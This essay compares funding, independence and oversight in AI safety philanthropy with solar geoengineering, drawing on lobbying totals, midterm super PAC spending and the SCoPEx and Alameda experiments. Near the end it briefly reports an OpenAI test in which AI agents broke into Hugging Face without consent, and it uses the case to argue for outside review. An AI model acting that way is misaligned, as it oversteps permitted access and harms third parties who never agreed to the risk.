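The companies may soon share more of this knowledge with one another. OpenAI has been lobbying for protection from competition law when rivals exchange information. Such exchanges could help a company fix a flaw that a competitor found first, but they would also leave independent researchers further behind unless the companies shared the information with them too.

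### Pay

Companies that can invest at this rate can also offer salaries that charities cannot match, along with shares, which charities do not have. By one estimate, Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion of shares to charity. If half of its 5,300 employees made those pledges, the average pledge would be nearly $9 million. Early employees raise that average, and a new recruit could not expect shares worth nearly as much.

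Donors could try to keep their researchers by matching company pay. If a company offered $300,000 a year more than a nonprofit, matching the offer for 1,000 researchers would cost $300 million a year, or 16 to 22 per cent of what AI safety donors may give in 2026, without adding any researchers. The companies could then raise their offers by another $300,000 for 0.04 per cent of the four big investors' capital spending.

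Training programmes such as MATS bring more than 100 newcomers into the field each year, so the most damaging losses are of experienced people who can lead a team or judge a proposal. Even the field's largest donor is short of staff and lost Holden Karnofsky to Anthropic.

A researcher who moves to a company can still contribute to AI safety, and may achieve more there with better access to models. The option to move also makes researchers less dependent on the dominant donor.

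This protection covers some people much better than others. Companies compete for people who can run experiments on large models, but they have little use for a campaigner who wants to halt AI development or a lawyer who drafts rules against them. Campaigners and lawyers like these have fewer alternatives to philanthropy, so the dominant donor has the most power over the work that companies are least likely to fund.

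Some people move the other way, and more may do so once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. Anyone who leaves with several million dollars could work for years without a grant. They could become the field's most independent researchers if they also sell their shares.

By SRM360's count, 51 per cent of geoengineering money has gone to research, mostly at universities. Stardust is too small to draw away many of the scientists doing that research, but the field is small too. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, Stardust's $75 million would pay for 250 person-years of work, while everyone else's average annual spending since 2021 would pay for about 93.

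### Lobbying in Washington

In Washington, donors' spending is much closer to that of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

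The companies' own filings for the third quarter add up to less, at $5.79 million. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, saying that Nvidia used a definition from the tax code and the other two used the lobbying law's. The figures are therefore not strictly comparable, even with each other.

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are all spending much more on lobbying than they did. Nvidia's spending rose most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying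 as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company.

Open Philanthropy gave $97 million in grants to a single think tank, Georgetown's CSET. That is more than two and a half times what the three companies have spent on lobbying since the start of 2024, by POGO's count, although the grants began in 2019. The comparison is some evidence that AI safety donors are not helpless beside the industry's lobbyists.

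But this comparison overstates the donors' influence. CSET's money paid for years of research, much of it on subjects no legislator was about to vote on, whereas a lobbyist can ask for a change to one clause of a bill while senators are writing it. Companies can also give officials things that don't appear in a lobbying budget, such as technical information nobody else has or the promise of a data centre in their state.

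### The 2026 elections

American charities cannot legally support or oppose candidates, so most AI safety philanthropy cannot pay for election campaigns. Companies and rich individuals can pay for campaigning through super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections.

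Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others. It wants light federal regulation. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
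|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Largest contest, a New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Official filings give lower totals, partly because they stop before the last weeks of the campaign. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's analysis of filings as of 20 October, which gives about $34 million for Leading the Future's network and $39 million for the groups that want stronger safeguards. Those figures cover only federal candidates. The story's overall total is $78.5 million, which is $5.5 million more than the two figures combined.

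Transfers between committees can also inflate spending totals. Leading the Future's main committee had raised $76 million by 14 October and paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding those transfers to what the other committees later spent counts the money twice.

Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and Libnanews report that Dario Amodei gave the Public First network $1 million and that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave $40 million to the network's associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition limits Anthropic's direct role in elections, but if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's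 other work, donors who don't impose such a condition can put more of their own money into campaigns.

The division in these elections was therefore partly between rival AI companies and their backers. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. It treats these donors as one small faction seeking policies that suit it. That is fair as a complaint about how much rich people are allowed to spend, but it obscures that some of this money funded opposite sides of the same primary.

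Investors also gave heavily to groups outside the two networks. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. That is about as much as the two AI networks spent together, but the investors have other business before the government, so AI may not explain every gift. Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs and later took back $25 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

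The spending had limited success. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost by 35 per cent to 39 even though the AI networks' spending for him exceeded their spending against him. Leading the Future's victory over him then angered OpenAI's staff so much that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

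Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculates that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Voters may have mattered more than the spending. Two-thirds of respondents to the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

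Equal spending also does not buy equal results in Congress, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. If a bill has a 60 per cent chance of passing the House, the same chance in the Senate and the same chance of being signed by the president, it has about a 22 per cent chance of becoming law. Opponents who cut its chance in the Senate to 40 per cent reduce that to about 14 per cent. Supporters would then have to raise its chance in the House to 90 per cent to bring the overall chance back to 22 per cent.

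### Small beside the industry, large among grantees

An AI safety donor can be a counterweight to the industry and still have dominant power within its own field, where its grants can determine which researchers have jobs. Coefficient Giving's $409 million in 2025 was 72 per cent of recorded AI safety philanthropy, but less than 0.06 per cent of what the four big investors expect to spend in 2026.

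Donors are a counterweight to companies only if they change how companies behave, and their record is mixed. Their grantees backed SB 1047 in California, but the governor vetoed it. Biden's executive order lasted less than 15 months. But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led work on state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Angry voters and the Federal Trade Commission may restrain the companies more than any grant does. The donors' fortunes also come largely from technology, which makes some of them awkward opponents of the industry.

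Companies also fund outsiders, which weakens the claim that one donor controls the independent field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute to Britain's Alignment Project. In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House they would accept external audits. An evaluator who can earn fees from several companies has less reason to worry about Coefficient Giving's opinion.

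But that evaluator has more reason to worry about the companies' opinions. An organisation might receive $6 million a year from a dominant donor and $4 million from companies whose models it tests. Its grantee dependence of 60 per cent looks unhealthy, but if the donor left and nobody replaced the money, the organisation would shrink and depend on the companies for all its funding as well as access to the models. A dominant donor can thus protect a grantee from the industry while limiting the grantee's independence from the donor.

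The industry's size is a good argument for having AI safety philanthropy, and probably for having more of it, but not for one donor supplying most of the money. Ten donors who gave the same total would counterbalance the companies just as well. A single donor can move faster and is easier for grantees to deal with, but a company trying to win over the field's funders would also have only one to persuade.

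### Is Stardust taking geoengineering the same way?

Three Israeli physicists, Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, founded Stardust in 2023. The company is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to release them from aircraft and monitor them, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Lowercarbon Capital led its $60 million funding round, and the other investors include Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company. Stardust wants to sell to governments, which are probably the only customers that would pay to cool the whole planet.

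Yedvab fears that governments will decide in ten years that they need the technology and find the engineering unfinished. In an email quoted by Marcus in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*, he wrote that "it would be irresponsible not to do the work now". Karnofsky made a similar point in 2013 about policymakers in an emergency. But if research finds the method too dangerous, a donor can still be satisfied, while Stardust's investors would lose their money.

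The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, calls solar geoengineering "inherently unpredictable", an objection that would also apply to work by a university or a government. Douglas MacMartin of Cornell has narrower objections. In IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), he is among critics who think that Stardust is moving too fast, exaggerates its claims and keeps its materials secret. They also think that a profit-making company should not develop such a technology. MacMartin accepts private donations if donors disclose them and stay out of the research, so he does not object simply to private money.

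Company-funded geoengineering most clearly resembles AI in its secrecy. Independent scientists can study sulphates or calcite without anyone's permission, but they cannot properly assess a particle whose composition Stardust withholds. If that particle became the leading candidate, geoengineering researchers would depend on a company for access, as many AI safety researchers already do. Stardust could avoid this by publishing the composition and giving samples to laboratories it does not pay. IO+ reported in March 2026 that the company planned outdoor tests as early as April, so outsiders needed that information soon.

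Funding commitments don't yet show a shift towards companies. SRM360 lists $101 million of philanthropic commitments from 2026 onwards, about $53 million from governments and none from commercial investors. If nobody committed anything more, Stardust's share of all money spent and committed would be 18 per cent, down from 28 per cent of the money through 2025. One more large funding round could reverse that fall, because the field is still so small.

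The biggest difference is who the customers are. AI companies sell to millions of people and firms, so they can grow while a government hesitates. Stardust has no such market, and governments could end its business by refusing to buy. Governments therefore have more power over Stardust than over OpenAI, and Stardust has a stronger reason to spend money persuading them.

Stardust would gain bargaining power after a government bought its particles. A country that had used them to cool the planet for decades could not stop suddenly without causing rapid warming, so it would struggle to refuse a higher price. A government could protect itself by buying the rights to the particle's design, or by keeping the means to switch to sulphur dioxide, which no company owns. It would have to do so before the first flight, while Stardust still needed the contract more than the government did.

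## Which safeguards carry over

Geoengineering researchers and their critics have spent about 15 years arguing over how to keep the field trustworthy. They have tried publishing who pays, restricting who may give, appointing independent reviewers, adding public money, and funding scientists in the countries most exposed to climate change. Each safeguard deals with a different problem. For instance, a public list of donors doesn't make funding less concentrated, and people who live near an experiment may still not consent to it after a second large funder joins.

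### Publishing who pays

Disclosure helps outsiders spot conflicts of interest and measure the concentration of funding, though it reduces neither. In geoengineering, SRM360 has recorded $267 million in funding, of which less than $200,000 (under 0.1 per cent) comes from sources it cannot identify. But we can infer little from that share about money that nobody has reported.

Talati and colleagues blame much of the secrecy on the lack of disclosure requirements for nonprofits, which are now the field's most prominent institutions. Nonprofits often pass on money from other donors, and more than 41 cents of every dollar donated in the United States goes through some intermediary. A scientist at the end of this chain may not know who paid for the work. Talati and her colleagues propose three minimum reforms:

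1. Researchers and organisations publish every source and amount of funding, including the original donor behind an intermediary, or state that they don't know it.
2. They publish a record of activities meant to affect real decisions, such as lobbying a government or holding a workshop to set a research agenda.
3. Journals make foundations that pass money on name the individual sources behind each paper.

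The Salata Institute's *The Harvard Solar Geoengineering Research Program* names 30 donors to the programme, including Gates and Open Philanthropy, but doesn't give the amounts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any one donor could have closed the programme by withdrawing. They know the size of Open Philanthropy's gift only because Open Philanthropy published it separately.

Donors' names are still useful without the amounts they gave. Chris and Crystal Sacca, the Pritzker Innovation Fund and the former Google executive Alan Eustace appear on Harvard's list. They also backed a cloud-brightening programme at the University of Washington, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. The two best-known American plans for outdoor experiments therefore shared several donors.

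Disclosure in AI safety is patchier. Manifund's list of funders relies partly on guesses, and Coefficient Giving's public database lacked at least three large grants for 2026. The first reform would suit AI safety well, especially once Anthropic's employees start giving through donor-advised funds. The second would have covered the AI licensing plan that a RAND researcher circulated privately in Congress. The third would achieve less, because many AI safety researchers publish online rather than in journals.

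Disclosure is still useful when companies provide the money, but a list of grants will miss some of the interests this money creates. A researcher who hopes to work for an AI company, for example, has a reason not to offend it. Researchers could declare their shares and any job offers, but nobody can make them disclose that they hope for a job.

### Limits on who gives, and how much

Harvard's programme refused anonymous gifts. It also refused donors who owed most of their current wealth or profits to fossil fuels, unless they could show no conflict of interest and a strong record on climate change. As a rough guide, staff rated each donor's fossil-fuel ties from 1 (none) to 5 (almost total) and lack of commitment to climate action from 1 (long devoted) to 5 (no visible interest). They multiplied the two ratings and rejected any donor who scored more than 10.

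The first two rows below are Harvard's own examples, neither of them actual donors. The others apply its scale to invented donors.

| Donor | Fossil-fuel ties | Lack of climate commitment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | 5 | 5 | 25 | Rejected |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 3 | 2 | 6 | Accepted |
| Oil investor with a modest climate record | 4 | 3 | 12 | Rejected |
| Coal owner with a strong climate record | 5 | 2 | 10 | Accepted, if free of conflicts |
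| Software investor with no interest in climate | 1 | 5 | 5 | Accepted |

The scale measures only one kind of conflict of interest, ties to fossil fuels. A donor without those ties always passes, even one who has invested in a company that hopes to sell solar geoengineering. The rules also set no limit on the size of a gift, so one acceptable donor could have paid for everything. Reflective, a geoengineering nonprofit, nevertheless copied the rules with small changes in its *Fundraising Policy* (2024).

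An AI safety group could adapt the rule against fossil-fuel ties to bar ties to AI companies, but it would give up much more funding. Geoengineering programmes could easily turn away oil money because, as far as anyone has found, the oil industry was offering hardly any. A strict version for AI safety could exclude Anthropic's founders, many of its employees and the OpenAI Foundation, who may soon be among the field's largest donors.

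Some AI safety groups limit how much they take instead, like the Coefficient Giving grantees that want only a minority of their money from any one source. Such a limit also restrains a group's growth. If a donor may supply at most a fraction c of a group's budget, and everyone else gives X, the most the donor can give is:

X × c / (1 − c)

If others give $1 million, a donor limited to half of the total funding can add $1 million, and one limited to a third can add $500,000. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures limit their funding of GiveWell's running costs to 20 per cent, and under that limit the donor could add $250,000. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one, which encourages grantees to find other donors.

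Money from AI companies could make these limits misleading. A group that got 40 per cent of its budget from Coefficient Giving and 60 per cent from 200 Anthropic employees would easily meet them. But all 200 employees would depend on the same share price, and many might resent a report criticising Anthropic. The group would be safer if it counted donors who share an employer or a fortune as one source.

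### Who reviews the work

Independence rules address conflicts of interest among the people who do or judge the research. In an early example, ten scientists and engineers on Harvard's balloon experiment, SCoPEx, promised not to file patents on the work, according to the Keutsch Group, the laboratory of the project's leader, the chemist Frank Keutsch. Harvard's programme wanted to forbid patents but found no legal way to do so. The promise probably cost the scientists little, because their balloon was not designed for use in a real cooling programme. By contrast, an AI researcher who gave up shares in a leading company might lose millions of dollars.

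The problem is harder for reviewers of AI companies. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, and Transformer suggests that a group like METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, might do the reviews. Such a group can refuse the companies' fees, but then someone else has to pay. Donations from Anthropic's employees would bring back the conflict of interest, and grants from Coefficient Giving would increase its share of the field's funding.

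AI companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the reviewers. No company could then reward a lenient reviewer with more work. The reviewers would still need access to the models, so the public body would need the power to demand it.

Such a body would also settle who appoints the reviewers, which became a dispute at Harvard. The Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance* describes how three outside experts recommended a chair with no significant ties to the research team, then helped the chair find other members of an advisory committee. The committee was independent of the researchers, but Harvard set it up, and it could only advise Harvard. An AI company that commissions its own reviewer has the same kind of control and far more money at stake.

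### ARIA and the AI Security Institute

A government can reduce both the concentration of funding and donors' influence over the research agenda by funding work that donors avoid. ARIA, the British research agency, did this in geoengineering. For example, the Simons Foundation excludes social science from its geoengineering grants, while ARIA paid for projects on governance and ethics as well as outdoor experiments.

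ARIA is a fragile counterweight because other governments have committed so little that a change in British policy could remove most of the public money. Public funding also does not amount to consent, since people in other countries never voted for ARIA.

The UK AI Security Institute is the nearest counterpart in AI, but it has partly followed the agenda of the dominant donor, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control, meaning safety measures that still work if a model tries to defeat them. It says researchers at the institute now work on AI control too. National AI safety institutes have also adopted cybersecurity and biology tests that Coefficient Giving helped pay for. This may simply be because the ideas were good. But to correct a donor's blind spots, a public body would have to pay for some work that the donor had rejected.

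The difference between the fields is clearest when public funding is compared with company money. ARIA's budget for climate cooling, about $77 million, is slightly more than Stardust has raised in total, though ARIA has not yet allocated all of it. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's research fund, the Alignment Project, is worth about 0.04 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its flotation. A government cannot match AI companies' spending, but it can pass laws requiring them to answer its questions.

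### The Degrees Initiative

People in poor countries may have the most to gain or lose from solar geoengineering. Yet SRM360 finds that funders in the Global North have provided more than 99 per cent of the money, and institutions there have received 97 per cent of it. About $7.8 million has reached 22 countries in the Global South, much of it through the Degrees Initiative, which has promised another $5.1 million. Scientists in those countries can now study how geoengineering might affect their own rainfall instead of relying on universities in Massachusetts or Chicago.

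This is representation among researchers, which falls well short of consent. A climate modeller in Jamaica or Kenya doesn't speak for her country, and she can't stop an experiment. Degrees has given more people a part in the research, but its reliance on a few donors and its modelling-only fund still limit what they can study.

AI safety's closest counterparts are its training programmes. Coefficient Giving says BlueDot Impact has trained more than 4,500 people, including some who now work at the United Nations. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its former trainees go on to work in AI safety and security. These programmes bring more people into the field, but they choose from those who already want to join it. They are not designed to represent workers whose jobs AI may replace, or countries without an AI company.

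A closer equivalent would give researchers in such countries their own budget and let them pick the questions. They might test whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. The Global South has received about 3 per cent of geoengineering money, and the same share of AI safety giving would have provided the fund with roughly $17 million in 2025. AI companies couldn't easily defeat such a fund by outspending it, because they have little reason to compete for most of its researchers. But the companies could still refuse to let those researchers study their strongest models.

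### SCoPEx

SCoPEx never flew, although it combined more of these safeguards than any earlier geoengineering experiment. Its donors' names were public, its gift rules excluded most fossil-fuel money, its scientists had given up patents, and it had an outside committee.

The researchers planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. They would then measure how the particles behaved in a plume about a kilometre long. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment and released no particles.

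Harvard set up the advisory committee in 2019. Its members planned to review the project's finances, scientific merit and legality, and to consult the public. A former chair recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that they started too late to influence the project's early decisions, because the project had already been under way for several years, at least on paper. Critics accused Harvard of creating the committee to justify the experiment. The committee and the researchers also struggled to agree on which of them should consult the public.

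In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous organisations in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in asking the committee to cancel the flight. In their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they complained that Harvard had arranged a launch without, as they understood it, speaking to the Swedish government, Swedish scientists or the Saami people. They put the word "independent" in quotation marks when describing the committee, which had no Swedish members and consisted almost entirely of Americans or US residents.

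The two sides also disagreed about what a small experiment had to justify. The researchers had argued that a single project should not have to settle whether deploying the technology would be ethical or who should decide. The signatories replied that those questions had to be settled first. Both had a point, because an experiment with two kilograms of chalk was too small an occasion for settling the future of the climate, but the Saami had no better forum for raising the larger questions, and the researchers wanted to proceed before one existed.

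That March the committee advised Harvard to suspend the flight until it had properly consulted people in Sweden, including Indigenous groups. The Keutsch Group said it fully supported the advice. Kahn and Levien (2021) reported the postponement in the *Harvard Crimson*. The Saami Council later sent a second letter of protest, and David Keith said the team might move the test to the United States, according to the *Crimson*.

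The consultation never took place. The researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. Shaw and Stock write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the balloon platform will probably be used for other stratospheric research. The ETC Group (2024), which had opposed SCoPEx since 2015, claimed a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations. The Saami and their allies did stop the Swedish flight, but their part in the final cancellation is less clear because the project also had technical problems.

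A better process might have brought the refusal sooner, but it probably wouldn't have produced consent. The signatories saw no acceptable reason to conduct SCoPEx "either in Sweden or elsewhere". They also wanted a full global consensus before anyone developed the technology, which a public meeting in Kiruna could not have provided.

### Alameda

In spring 2024, University of Washington researchers sprayed tiny sea-salt particles across the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They were studying how the particles behaved in different weather and did not try to brighten any clouds. According to Scientific American, the organisers did not widely announce the test because they wanted to avoid a public backlash.

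The city's leaders learned of the test afterwards and asked the team to pause in May, saying it violated the museum's lease. Sarah Doherty, the programme's director, told the council that her team had wrongly assumed the museum's arrangements with the city covered the work. The Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the researchers had sprayed on six days, for less than three minutes at a time.

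Experts the city hired found little or no risk to people or wildlife, and city staff recommended letting the test continue, possibly with air monitors. On 5 June the five councillors voted unanimously to end it. Karlamangla and Flavelle (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that one councillor did not want the community to bear the risk, and that the mayor had no great desire "to be on the cutting edge". Another councillor, Malia Vella, said that approval would reward the researchers for disclosing nothing.

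None of these reasons concerned the donors. A rule about who may give would not have saved the experiment, and replacing the donors with public money probably would not have either. The donors who answered journalists' questions afterwards were undeterred. Rachel Pritzker called the museum test "a fantastic model for educating the public".

### Openness without consent

Harvard's SCoPEx team told the public a great deal but never released any particles, while the Washington team sprayed for about 20 minutes without having told the city. A researcher could conclude that secrecy works better, and one of SCoPEx's lead investigators came close to saying so: "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The former committee chair fears that others will draw the same lesson.

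Secrecy only works for someone who needs very little data. The Washington team had spent years building its sprayer and expected to use it in Alameda for months or even years. Secrecy also lost the team trust that it would need later, because it was already considering a test covering 3,900 square miles, as E&E News found. If the researchers had asked the city first, the council might well have approved a test that its own staff thought safe. The case for asking was weaker in Sweden, where the opponents rejected the whole technology.

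Researchers have more reason to be open if they might actually get permission. Members of the SCoPEx committee argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that setting common rules in advance can reduce these tensions. Under such rules, a team would know whom to ask and what evidence to bring, and a community would hear about the experiment before anyone signed a contract. The rules would have to let the community refuse, because consultation would otherwise only publicize the experiment.

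Alameda could stop the spraying because it leased the site to the museum, but the Saami had no such power and had to persuade Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation. Both research teams then considered moving, so a community could refuse to host the work but could not prevent it from happening elsewhere. A local veto also gives no say to people elsewhere who want the research. A young climate activist from Honduras asked Alameda's council to let the test continue because it might help countries like his.

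### Where could a community refuse AI?

AI companies need land and electricity for their data centres, so a city can refuse to host one. Dozens of American cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. But residents of a city that blocks a data centre will still be affected by AI systems trained in other places. A refusal is also less of an obstacle to a company that can afford to build elsewhere than it was to a university project costing about $1 million a year.

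Most AI safety research has no comparable site, and much of it doesn't need a community's permission. A researcher who studies a model's inner workings puts nobody else at risk. Universities normally require consent from people who take part in experiments, but this requirement protects participants and gives the wider public no say.

Some tests of dangerous AI abilities put outsiders at risk. In one OpenAI test, agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff and users had no chance to refuse the test. Harvard, by comparison, would not launch even a balloon that released no particles until an outside committee had agreed. A similar rule would suit AI tests that could cause harm beyond the company's own computers. The committee would need the power to stop a test, and people who run systems that might be attacked should have seats on it.

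A powerful model may affect people everywhere, and no committee of that kind could consent to its release on their behalf. An elected government has a better claim to decide, and Anthropic's draft bill would let the American government block the most dangerous releases. People in other countries would still have no vote, which would leave them in much the same position as the Saami when Harvard chose its committee.
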